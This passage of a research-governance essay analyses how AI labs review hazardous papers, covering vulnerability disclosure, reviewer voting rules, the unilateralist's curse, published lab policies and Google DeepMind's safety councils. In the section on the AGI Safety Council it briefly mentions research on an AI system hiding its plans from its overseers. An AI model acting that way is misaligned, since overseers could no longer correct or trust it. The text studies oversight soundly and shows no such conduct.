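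The arrangement has a conflict of interest. Alexanian works for IBBIS, which controls the data from her own study, and Microsoft gave IBBIS a permanent endowment to run the programme. That is better than an annual grant, because IBBIS doesn't have to please Microsoft every year to keep the money. Even so, a scientist who suspects that the fixes don't work must apply to a co-author's employer for the evidence. It would help to recuse anyone with ties to the authors from those decisions and to publish the number of applications and refusals.

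Few research groups could afford to copy this. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, told the National Academies workshop that similar tiered access to biological AI tools would be too expensive for independent academics and small startups. Her organisation has since published a proposal for it, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). A large AI lab could afford it. Wittmann hoped that the next team would not need another year and a half, now that it had an example to follow.

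### Telling the affected party first

Horvitz's team took its method from computer security, where coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a long-established practice. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the organisation that can fix it and sets a date for publication, commonly 90 days away. The finder publishes the details after the organisation has distributed a fix, or can publish anyway if the deadline passes without one. Without a deadline, a company could keep an embarrassing flaw secret indefinitely by delaying the repair. Finders may allow more time for a difficult fix, or less if criminals are already using the flaw.

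The affected party is an expert reviewer with a strong conflict of interest. Its engineers know better than anyone what the flaw could do, but its managers would usually prefer the news to come out later or not at all. A lab should take its advice on how severe the flaw is and be more sceptical about the publication date it prefers.

Vulnerability disclosure works best when one company can repair one product. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi, in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, explain that biological screening tools tend to share flaws because these come from changes in biological understanding and problems in public databases. Telling one toolmaker leaves the others exposed, but telling all of them increases the chance of a leak. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, founded in 2024, has written data-sharing agreements for such cases. Its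 members have taken part in several coordinated responses, including the one to the Microsoft study, and the consortium is setting up a standing working group.

Cryptography can be harder still, because a weakness in the mathematics may affect thousands of products and take years to fix. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". The government had referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December that urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

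Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography to the first half of 2027, but gave no date or condition for releasing the details. It is unclear whether the government only advised them or could have stopped them from publishing.

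The consultation did not produce a clear announcement. Johnson (2026) called the process "messy and confusing" in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*. Anthropic had recently released separate work on theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, which had to be distinguished from the secret finding. Neither the companies nor the government named the standards affected by the secret finding, or said whether it weakened them or broke them completely. Without those details, people online feared that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

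The companies had a reason to say little, because naming the affected standards might have told attackers where to look. But they could have given the reassurance about post-quantum standards on 2 December instead of three days later. Reviewers who advise on withholding a result should also read the announcement and say which facts would calm the public without helping an attacker.

Both sides of this consultation had their own interests. The National Security Agency, which issued the 2 December announcement, protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that others don't know about. The companies used the statement to argue against slowing legitimate research in cryptography. Consulting an independent academic cryptographer in confidence might also have been useful. The statement quotes one, Shafi Goldwasser, in support of continued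 research, but does not say that she reviewed the findings.

### Choosing and briefing two reviewers

Two reviewers are enough for most papers. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless paper and the lab gives in to every objection, two independent reviewers would hold up 19% of harmless papers, and 10 would hold up 65%. Someone involved in the review who is not an author of the paper should run the procedure proposed below.

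1. Write the question before choosing anyone, and make it as factual as those in the author's questionnaire. "What could a trained microbiologist do with this paper that they couldn't do with published sources?" is a good one.
2. Choose people who know different things. One should understand how the harm would happen in practice, and the other should understand the defences. At least one should work outside the lab, and neither should be a recent collaborator or a direct competitor of the authors.
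3. Settle the terms before describing the paper. Name only the field in the first message. Offer a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict, ask about conflicts of interest, agree on a deadline of perhaps 10 working days and sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement should let reviewers report a serious danger to the authorities.
4. Let them read the paper and code on a computer that the lab controls, and leave out any raw data they don't need. Keep a list of who has seen what.
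5. Collect their answers in writing before they talk to each other. Each should identify the passages that matter, cite what is already public, state how confident they are and recommend an outcome.

EvolutionaryScale, a startup that makes AI models of proteins, similarly gave its outside reviewers set criteria and asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. Nick Sofroniew of the company told the National Academies workshop that the reviewers had agreed fairly easily, unlike the experts in the Microsoft study. They may have agreed partly because they set aside the hypothetical risks that experts argue about most. A lab should ask about those risks separately, so that reviewers can mention them without turning every answer into speculation.

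If the two reviewers disagree, the lab should find out whether they disagree about a fact or about how much risk to accept. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether a laboratory step works, a third specialist may be able to answer the question without seeing the paper. Some facts have to remain uncertain. As Diggans pointed out, nobody can responsibly make a suspicious protein to see whether it would be an excellent weapon.

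When reviewers disagree because they accept different amounts of risk, more discussion probably won't help. Both written opinions should go to whoever has the final say, and neither reviewer should have a veto. The lab should not keep cutting the paper until the more cautious reviewer stops objecting, since that gives this reviewer the decision without the responsibility for it. In the meantime, the lab can hold back the disputed passage and set a date to reconsider, because publication can't be undone. If the paper describes a flaw in a system that people are using, the lab should not wait for the reviewers to agree before telling whoever can fix it.

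## Choosing who has the final say

The final say is the power to approve or refuse a paper without further approval inside the lab, whereas a veto is only the power to stop one. A lab can easily end up with several vetoes and no final say. For instance, if a lawyer, a policy adviser and the research lead must all sign a form and nobody can settle a disagreement among them, the slowest or most stubborn of the three effectively decides.

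### The candidates

Authors know the work better than anyone, and the Microsoft team that withheld part of its protein study showed how careful authors can be. But most authors need publications for their careers and know little about how a criminal would use their results, so they will tend to release too much if they have the final say.

A research lead can decide within a day and reads enough papers to treat similar ones alike. Leads are well placed to judge whether a literature review is adequate, but less so to judge a hazard outside their own field or a paper that will annoy their superiors. They will probably be too lenient with impressive papers and too strict with awkward ones.

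Committees exist because people hesitate to trust one individual with an important decision. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Sah and Stiglitz describe an implicit belief that a group avoids some of the worst errors, but they also list the time it takes among its drawbacks. A committee such as Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council can combine kinds of knowledge that no single person has. But its members may defer to the most senior person, and no single member has to defend the decision afterwards.

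Lawyers and policy staff see dangers that scientists miss, and if publishing would break a law or a contract, their objection should be final. Otherwise they are a poor choice to have the final say. People will blame a lawyer for approving a paper that leads to a lawsuit, but hardly ever for blocking a useful one, so it is safer for the lawyer to refuse.

The chief executive is the only employee who can weigh every kind of objection, and can accept a commercial loss for public safety. But chief executives have little time, so they often have to decide from a summary. They are also responsible for both the company's revenue and its conduct.

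A board can overrule the chief executive and is less exposed to the daily pressure to ship products. But it meets too rarely to handle conference deadlines and knows mostly what managers tell it. Boards are better at approving the publication rule than at applying it, except perhaps to one or two extraordinary papers a year.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes moving part of the decision outside the lab. High-risk organisations would submit results to verification authorities, which would check before publication that the work was not of a restricted kind, possibly using automated classifiers to save time. American law has precedents for this. The Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapons design information by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government prohibit publication of some patent applications. An outside authority has no stake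 in the lab's share price, but its officials have the lawyer's problem in a worse form, since they would be blamed for a catastrophe and get no credit for a good paper.

For hazards, a small committee with a named chair is the best of these options. The lab can partly calculate how small the committee should be and how many members must agree.

### How approval rules combine mistakes

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve a project independently, so one approval is enough. In their later paper, they added committees and asked how much agreement a committee should require.

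Suppose each reviewer passes a safe paper with probability 0.9 and a hazardous one with probability 0.3. Let *q* be the probability that one reviewer approves, and assume that *n* reviewers judge independently. If every reviewer holds a veto, the paper passes with probability *q*ⁿ. If any one approval is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If at least two of three must approve, it is 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³. The last two columns of the table, explained below, don't assume independence.

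| Rule | Safe papers passed | Hazardous papers passed | Safe, judgement half shared | Hazardous, judgement half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| All four must approve | 66% | 0.8% | 78% | 15% |
| Any one of four | over 99.9% | 76% | 95% | 53% |
| Two of three | 97% | 22% | 94% | 26% |
| Three of four | 95% | 8% | 92% | 19% |

Giving four reviewers a veto each stops nearly every hazardous paper but also a third of the safe ones. Requiring approval from two of three reviewers passes more safe papers and fewer hazardous ones than relying on a single reviewer. Requiring approval from three of four is also better on both counts than giving two reviewers a veto each, which would pass 81% of safe papers and 9% of hazardous ones, but it takes four reviewers instead of two.

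In a chain of vetoes, the person at the top also sees only the papers that everyone below has approved. If a chief executive is fourth in the chain, the three people below have already refused 27% of the safe papers. The chief executive has the final say over approvals, but someone more junior made the final decision on each of those refused papers.

The best rule depends on how many of the papers are dangerous. In the illustrative lab described earlier, 10 of 500 papers are hazardous. Requiring four approvals for every paper would block 169 harmless papers a year, while two of three would block 14. The stricter rule would stop about two more hazardous papers, at a cost of roughly 75 harmless ones each. The 13 papers that reach the council are a different matter, because about 8 of them are hazardous. There, switching from two of three to four vetoes costs about one harmless paper for each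 extra hazardous one stopped. So if a lab wants vetoes at all, it should use them at the end of the process, on the few papers that earlier readers couldn't clear. (These are also the hardest papers, so the reviewers' real error rates would probably be worse than the ones assumed here.)

Like the earlier example of two first readers, all of this assumes that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. We can crudely model shared blind spots by supposing that the reviewers effectively share one judgement on half of all papers and judge independently on the other half. If *R* is the pass rate with full independence, the new pass rate is the average of *q* and *R*.

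The last two columns of the table show that with four vetoes, the share of hazardous papers that get through rises from 0.8% to 15%. The lab loses most of its protection but still blocks 22% of the safe papers, which is most of the share it blocked before. If the reviewers always agree, every rule in the table gives the same result as one reviewer.

### When one person can decide for everyone

Whether or not a lab adopts the "any one of four" rule, it applies whenever several people know a secret and each can reveal it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave the example of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most of them think that publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. Everyone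 in the example means well, but the person most optimistic about publishing decides for the whole group.

In their model, *N* people each estimate the value *V* of an action, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each estimate is *V* plus a random error, and each person acts if their estimate is above zero. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, one person wrongly acts with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of *N* does so with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ. If *V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person wrongly acts 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

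Inside a company, employment contracts and the fear of dismissal keep most authors from publishing without approval. The curse matters more between companies. If four labs discover the same dangerous method, each has the final say over its own paper, and the most optimistic lab can publish the method even if the other three would not. Labs that know about each other's results can at least agree on what to release, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their joint statement on cryptography.

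The curse also works in reverse, when any member of a group can block something good. Bostrom and colleagues illustrated this with the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld promised to release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed, so if a paper's true value is +1 and four people hold vetoes, at least one of them will wrongly stop it about half the time. The most pessimistic reviewer decides, even if all four are honest and equally competent.

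Bostrom and colleagues considered several remedies. People can share what they know, although when the information is dangerous, they may disagree about whether to share it at all. They can also allow for the curse when they decide. Under the model's assumptions, if two people are able to act, each should do so only if they estimate the value to be above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. By symmetry, a reviewer who holds one of four vetoes should use it only when their estimate is below −1, rather than whenever it is below zero. Before vetoing a paper, a reviewer should imagine being the only one to object and ask what the other three might have understood better.

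The third remedy is to let one person decide or to take a vote. The philosophers pointed out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards action, though it would not correct that person's own mistakes. A majority vote did better in their model, coming close to the best possible result, because it follows the middle opinion and ignores the extremes.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raised the serious objection that people acting alone against the wishes of their peers have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the others with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues replied that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right balance.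 *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up the objection and argues that the historical record favours unilateral action.

For AI labs, the strength of the objection depends on the paper. Employees already have strong reasons not to publish on their own, so an over-cautious veto is the more likely problem when a paper is merely embarrassing. A pathogen's genome is different because a single release makes it public and can't be undone.

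### What organisations have written down

The most detailed public rule is the *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) of Conjecture, a small startup that works on making AI safe. It covers findings that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and explicitly leaves out "PR hazards". It classes each project as secret (open to listed individuals), private (open to certain groups) or public (open to everyone).

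A coordinator has access to all the secrets. In 2022 this was Connor Leahy, the chief executive, with three named colleagues next in line. Anyone who wants to let another person into a secret project must first ask the project leader and give the other members a chance to object. If somebody objects, the coordinator decides. If nobody does, he can still veto the new person, but only if he has private information that makes adding them a bad idea. That is a good restriction because it prevents him from overruling the group just because he is more nervous than they are.

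Conjecture made it much easier to restrict a project than to make it public. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy had to justify saying no. A private project could become public only if every member agreed, along with a "strong majority" of trusted outsiders, whom Conjecture was still recruiting. Suppose a project has four members and there are four outsiders, of whom three make a strong majority. With the error rates used above and independent judgements, this rule would release 62% of safe results and fewer than one in 1,000 hazardous ones. That may suit a company whose main fear is speeding up AI. But Conjecture gave the outsiders no deadline, and the policy has no procedure for a researcher whose colleague keeps refusing.

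The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, went further in one respect. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* announced that most of MIRI's results would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release". MIRI said nobody could easily predict which theoretical insights would help others build more powerful AI. Its researchers had also been avoiding ideas that might be unsafe to share, and reported thinking more freely in closed sessions. MIRI expected substantial drawbacks, including more difficulty recruiting, raising money and getting useful criticism.

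The announcement doesn't specify who decides whether to release a result. When results are secret by default, it hardly matters who can refuse release, because a result also stays secret if everyone is too busy to review it. This is tolerable at a small nonprofit whose staff believe in the policy, but at a large company an author could wait a year for an answer without anyone refusing the paper or giving a reason.

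*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes the reverse. Authors would release their material unless a committee signed a five-part form describing who could misuse the material and how, the likely harm, whether redaction or limited access would help, how much to disclose and when to reconsider. If any part was missing, the committee would have grounds not to approve the restriction. The committee would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study and an outside expert. A lab's own safety team could replace the outside expert where the knowledge was proprietary, but important safety claims would still need a named external reviewer.

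This is a better default for most papers, but the proposal has no voting rule. If all three people must sign, the lead researcher can block a restriction on their own paper.

OpenAI and Anthropic have written down who makes decisions about models, but an author can learn little from this about who makes decisions about papers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers models regulated under Californian and European law. The arrangement may have changed since August 2026, when eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported on new controls.

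Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the "ultimate determination" on the company's risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models, to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Neither the approval procedure nor the governance section has a rule for disagreements between them. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that appoints some of the directors, must also approve the report.

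Labs would be sensible to borrow that last provision for papers and require higher approval whenever a decision to release a hazardous result depends on the argument that someone else will publish it soon anyway. That argument is sometimes correct, but it's hard to check and suits the people making it.

At Anthropic, any one of the chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can also declare that a public report leaves out information an outside safety researcher would need. If the report covers the most capable models, Anthropic must then get an external review. A single over-cautious person can therefore cause extra work but can't stop anything, which is much less harmful than a veto. In April, Anthropic (2026) separately gave the trust the power to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

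### Officials who may stop research but not approve it

US rules for research on human subjects divide the final say more carefully. Under the Common Rule, a regulation shared by many federal agencies, institutional review boards (IRBs) approve these studies before they begin. The US health department's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (HHS, 2018) allows university or hospital officials to stop a study their board has approved, but not to approve one it has refused. The same wording was still in the federal code in 2026, in eCFR's *Review by Institution*.

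Someone who wants a study to go ahead therefore can't get round the board by appealing to the university's president. An AI lab could copy this for hazards, so that no executive could release a paper the hazard committee had refused. In the terms used above, adding an official with a veto to a two-of-three committee lowers the share of hazardous papers that get through from 22% to 6%, and the share of safe ones from 97% to 87%.

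But the rule protects research subjects, not authors. If Google had adopted it in 2020, Dean could still have refused Gebru's paper, because the rule lets officials stop research. A lab that applied it to every kind of objection would let its executives veto embarrassing papers in the name of safety.

Several of the smaller provisions transfer well:

- A board has at least five members. At least one must be a nonscientist and at least one must have no other connection with the institution.
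- Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in reviewing a project, except to provide information the board asks for.
- The board may invite outside experts, but they may not vote.
- One experienced member can approve a low-risk study alone but cannot refuse it. Only the full procedure can do that.
- If the board refuses a study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond.

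The conflict rule would remove the lead researcher from the committee that *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes. Barring experts from voting is more debatable. It keeps responsibility with the permanent members, but it could leave the decision on a virology paper to five people with no knowledge of virology.

Labs shouldn't copy the scope of IRB review. HHS instructs the boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so an IRB's approval means that a study treats its subjects acceptably. A lab should not take it as evidence that the resulting paper is safe to publish.

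### Writing the rule down

A lab should be able to fit the rule for hazards on one page. For the illustrative lab, it might read:

The research lead decides on papers that the specialist has cleared. A panel of three decides on the rest: the head of safety research, who chairs it, a specialist in the field and a reviewer from outside the lab. Each has a named deputy. A paper needs two written approvals to be released, and nobody may vote on a paper by a recent collaborator or direct competitor. Members have ten working days to vote. If one is absent, late or conflicted, their deputy has five more to vote. If the vote is then tied, the panel releases everything except the disputed passage, and the chair has 30 days to find a third voter. If the passage can't be separated, the panel holds the whole paper. The chief executive may stop a paper on hazard grounds within five working days of its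 approval, with written reasons, but may not release one that the panel has refused. Every refusal includes a date for reconsidering it.

Deputies stand in for absent members because absences change the voting rule without anyone noticing. If one of the three members is away and a paper still needs two approvals, either of the other two can veto it, and the chance that a safe paper passes falls from 97% to 81%.

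The Common Rule has a subtler version of this problem because it requires a majority of members to attend and a majority of those present to approve. With the error rates used above, a five-person board passes 22% of hazardous projects if three members attend (two approvals needed), 8% if four attend (three needed) and 16% if all five attend (three needed). Whoever schedules the meeting can therefore affect the result. Fixing the number of voters, with deputies for absent members, avoids this.

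A tied vote on an IRB means refusal, because approval needs a majority. That is reasonable when the alternative is to expose a patient to a dangerous experiment. With a paper, the lab can often withhold only the disputed passage, which does less damage than refusing the whole paper, though some papers contain little besides the disputed material.

The review period should start when the author has submitted everything on a published list, so that a reviewer can't restart it by asking for one more document. If a reviewer misses the deadline, their vote should pass to someone else, and silence should never count as a vote for or against publication. If a conference deadline falls before the review deadline, the author has submitted too late and should wait for the next conference.

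The panel should also keep minutes, as IRBs must, recording the votes for and against, the abstentions and a summary of what members disagreed about. After a few years, these would show how often the third member's vote had changed a decision. If it never had, the lab would have good reason to suspect that its three reviewers thought alike.

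## Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) may be the closest real counterpart to the hazard panel proposed above. The lab doesn't appear to have published the council's rules. Outsiders know about it only from brief mentions in letters, technical reports, job adverts and web pages. Google and the lab wrote these over four years for different readers, and the descriptions aren't quite consistent.

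### From committee to council

The council succeeded DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which held the fortnightly meetings mentioned earlier. In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) wrote that the committee included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy staff. By their account, members regularly suggested changing or slowing down research, and identified projects that needed more outside advice. They gave no example of a project that the committee had slowed.

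The name changed sometime in the following year. In a June interview with the lab's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, The Next Web (2023) still described an "internal review committee". In an October letter to the British government, Google DeepMind (2023) used the present name and wrote that the council had been holding regular review meetings for more than five years. That period includes the time when the committee had its old name, so the two are almost certainly the same body.

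According to the letter, the members are a rotating set of the lab's senior leaders, chosen to represent different teams and functions. The 2022 account stressed the members' disciplines rather than their rank. Senior people can more easily get their advice followed, but they also run the teams that want to publish papers and release products. The lab has named only the co-chairs, Ibrahim and its vice-president for responsibility, Helen King.

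The council judges work against Google's AI Principles. The version quoted in the letter listed seven objectives, including social benefit, safety testing and scientific excellence, and ruled out four kinds of technology, including weapons. The most useful passage for a flagged paper covered overall harm. If there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only where it believed that the benefits "substantially" outweighed the risks.

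Google wrote its 2018 AI Principles for applications, not papers, and none of the seven objectives mentioned competitors or the company's image. A council that kept to them would find it hard to justify holding back a paper because it might help a rival. DeepMind's own Operating Principles in 2022 included a commitment to "sharing knowledge responsibly", which is closer to the question a publication reviewer has to answer. Google updated its AI Principles in 2025, so authors can't rely on the 2018 wording.

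### The staff who prepare the cases

The council's senior leaders meet every couple of weeks and can judge only what others bring to them. In 2023 the Responsible Development and Innovation team, which later worked on the AlphaFold 3 assessment, did most of this work. If a proposed model might be risky, the team and the model's developers filled in a standardised Ethics and Safety Assessment. It listed the specific risks and benefits, how each might come about and what the developers would do about the risks. The team updated it as the model progressed.

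In a recent job advert, *Research Strategist, Emerging Impacts Team, DeepMind*, Google sought someone to lead ethics and safety reviews and "frequently" present project assessments to the council. For models, the council also sees test results. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on a family of Google's models, a group outside the development team runs these tests and keeps the test data from the developers.

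Whoever writes the assessment largely determines which risks the council hears about. Model developers help write the assessments of their own models, so they at least know what those contain. The lab has not said whether a flagged paper's author can read the assessment, reply to it or attend the meeting.

### The other councils

A separate AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI). It covers misuse, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and what the lab called structural risks. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the lab and its chief AGI scientist, leads the council. In 2024 Google DeepMind advertised for the first employee to support the council's operations, who would also help define how it worked. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the council makes recommendations on safety measures and works closely with the RSC. A paper on how an AI system could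 hide its plans from its overseers might reasonably go to either council. It is not clear which one would prevail if they disagreed.

Google has its own bodies above and alongside these. A Responsible AI Council appears in the 2023 letter, and Google described two more forums in its February 2026 progress report.

| Body | Known members | Subject | Documented power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Rotating senior leaders of Google DeepMind | Ethics and safety of research, projects and collaborations | Recommends |
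| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Extreme risks from AGI | Recommends |
| Launch Review forum | None named | Google DeepMind's model releases | Approves |
| Responsible AI Council | Senior Google executives | New and high-risk issues with models | Assesses |
| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior management and directors of its parent company, Alphabet | Long-term opportunities and risks of AGI | Recommends |

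Launch Review is the only forum with a documented power to approve anything, and it deals with models. Google's description of its governance forums doesn't mention the RSC. The council may now advise the forum, or it may have lost influence since 2023. The omission is weak evidence either way, since the description is a short summary for the public.

### Whether the council decides or advises

Nearly everything the lab has written suggests that the council's role is advisory. In the 2023 letter, the council "makes recommendations" about whether, and on what conditions, to continue developing or deploying a model. *Gemini 2.5* calls it "our governance body", but describes it as giving feedback and says it "informs release decisions". Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes the council as evaluating work and "advising and partnering with research and product teams".

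The exception is *Imagen 3* (2024), a technical report on an image generator, which describes the council reviewing a model's performance "to make release decisions". This could mean that the council makes the decisions, or that it reviews the model so that someone else can make them. Even if the council decided whether to release models in 2024, Google said that the Launch Review forum had that power by February 2026.

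The RSC has no documented final say or veto. Nothing public suggests that its refusal would bind Google DeepMind's officials the way a university review board's refusal of a study binds the university's officials.

Advice from senior leaders can still have a lot of influence, since few researchers would want to go ahead after the chief operating officer had recommended stopping. The council can also initiate work. The 2023 letter gave it some credit for SynthID, a tool that marks AI-generated content with a hidden watermark. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a paper from the lab, describes both of the lab's councils as steering and requesting work in areas critical to safety. But an executive can overrule an adviser without breaking any rule, and outsiders won't know unless someone publishes the advice.

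The lab's newer safety rules do little to clarify who decides. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks from its models. For low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers, it allows "the appropriate governance function" to accept the risk without the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the update overall but called its new governance section "thin" and noted that much still depends on internal judgement.

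### The release of AlphaFold

The fullest account of the old committee's role in a publication concerns AlphaFold 2, the protein-structure model that preceded AlphaFold 3. In 2020 the lab was preparing for CASP, an assessment held every two years in which entrants predict protein structures that experimenters have only just worked out. When it became clear that AlphaFold might do extremely well, the lab asked what research the system would speed up, what might go wrong and how to share the system.

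Many of these questions were outside the lab's expertise, so it consulted more than 30 specialists in fields such as biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights. From these discussions, the lab concluded that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins, because many practical barriers remained. Many of the specialists argued strongly for free and widespread access.

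The specialists' advice clearly changed the release in one respect. The lab had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the specialists convinced it to include them and show users how reliable each part of a prediction was.

The Institutional Review Committee then "endorsed" a set of releases, including two papers in *Nature*, the code, and a free database built with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public research body. The database began with the proteins in the human body and had grown to more than 200 million structures by 2022. Reviewing papers, code and data together makes sense because a reviewer who sees only the paper may miss a hazard in the code.

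Kavukcuoglu and colleagues were writing about a success after the event, and they leave out most of what an author would want to know. Their word "endorsed" suggests that the committee agreed to a plan that others had drawn up, but they don't say whether the lab could have gone ahead without the endorsement, or whether anyone on the committee objected. AlphaFold was also an easy case, since the advisers saw large benefits and little danger. A case in which the committee opposed a paper that executives wanted to publish, or supported one that they wanted to stop, would be more informative, but none is public.

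Basic facts about the council's work on papers are also missing:

- how many papers it has considered, and how many it has advised the lab to refuse or change;
- whether members vote, and how many must be present;
- whether anyone keeps minutes;
- whether an author can ask it to reconsider, or go to someone else.

Google DeepMind also hasn't published its rule for choosing which papers go to the council. It must clear most of them some other way. If the illustrative lab with 500 papers a year sent every paper to a council that met every two weeks, the members would have about 19 to review at each meeting, as well as all the projects and collaborations. In 2022 Google DeepMind listed "papers" among what the committee evaluated. Its current list is "research, projects and collaborations", which presumably still includes papers. None of these documents connects the council with the six-month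 embargo on some of the lab's papers.

### The changes of August and September 2026

On 5 August 2026, Google announced new leadership for DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis told staff that Hassabis, who had led DeepMind since its early days, would become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Hassabis gave up day-to-day management. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who is listed first on the 2022 AlphaFold account, took over the lab and reports to Pichai. Jeff Dean, who had defended the decision against Gebru's paper in 2020, left to start a company.

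A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions for DeepMind (Cai, 2026, *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). That is the clearest public statement of who can overrule the council. A dispute over a single paper may not count as a major decision, but if it went to the top of the lab, it would reach an executive who also runs the development of Google's Gemini models and the Gemini app. That would give an author reason to worry if their paper exposed a flaw in Gemini.

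Cai also reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told a staff meeting on 6 August that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind to corporate Google. Three sources recalled the leaders saying that day-to-day work at the lab would stay the same.

In late August, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was transferring a 90-person AI responsibility team to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The newspaper had seen an internal email and message-board discussions. The team, which appears to be the group that King led, did work that included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarised the report, and DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind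 overhaul* (2026) dated the wider reorganisation to early September.

Some members objected that the move would make their research less independent and weaken their ability to detect threats. They expected to see less of the Gemini developers' work, which would make it harder to decide which questions to study. Some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but the company refused. Google denied that its safety programmes would suffer, and said that grouping its responsibility teams together would help them advise better on the safety of its models and products.

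Google had made the staff's argument itself two years earlier. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that responsible AI teams from Google's research division were moving into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". There may be a good case for grouping these teams together instead, but in its statement Google did not explain why being close to the models had become less important. The staff's objections were predictions made before the move, and there is no public evidence yet that the team missed a risk because of it.

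At least some of the people who write the council's assessments were probably among the 90, because the duties overlap, but the reports don't confirm this. It matters for publication review because, if they were, the council now depends on assessments by people whose managers are responsible for Google's relations with governments.

It isn't certain that the council still exists. Neither the August memos nor the reports of the transfer mention it. In November 2026, the lab's *Responsibility & Safety* page described the council in the present tense, with Ibrahim and King as co-chairs. But the page listed Ibrahim as chief operating officer, while Royle's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns…* (*Fortune*, 6 August 2026) had called her the "chief AI readiness officer". The page's description of the council's work also matches, almost word for word, a slide that a Google DeepMind policy manager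 presented in September 2024, in Belias's *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*. The lab may not have updated the text.

The council probably still exists, since nobody has reported its closure, and Ibrahim and King probably still chair it. If King moved with her team, one of the two chairs now works in the division that lobbies for Google.

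## How Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI tightened control in 2025 and 2026

Between April 2025 and April 2026, four news organisations reported that Google DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI had made it harder for their researchers to publish. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* listed companies' growing secrecy about research among the things slowing the field down. None of the three companies appears to have published its new rules, so most of the evidence comes from current and former employees, few of whom gave their names. These employees are fairly clear about what became harder, but much vaguer about who now decides.

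### Google DeepMind adds approvals and an embargo

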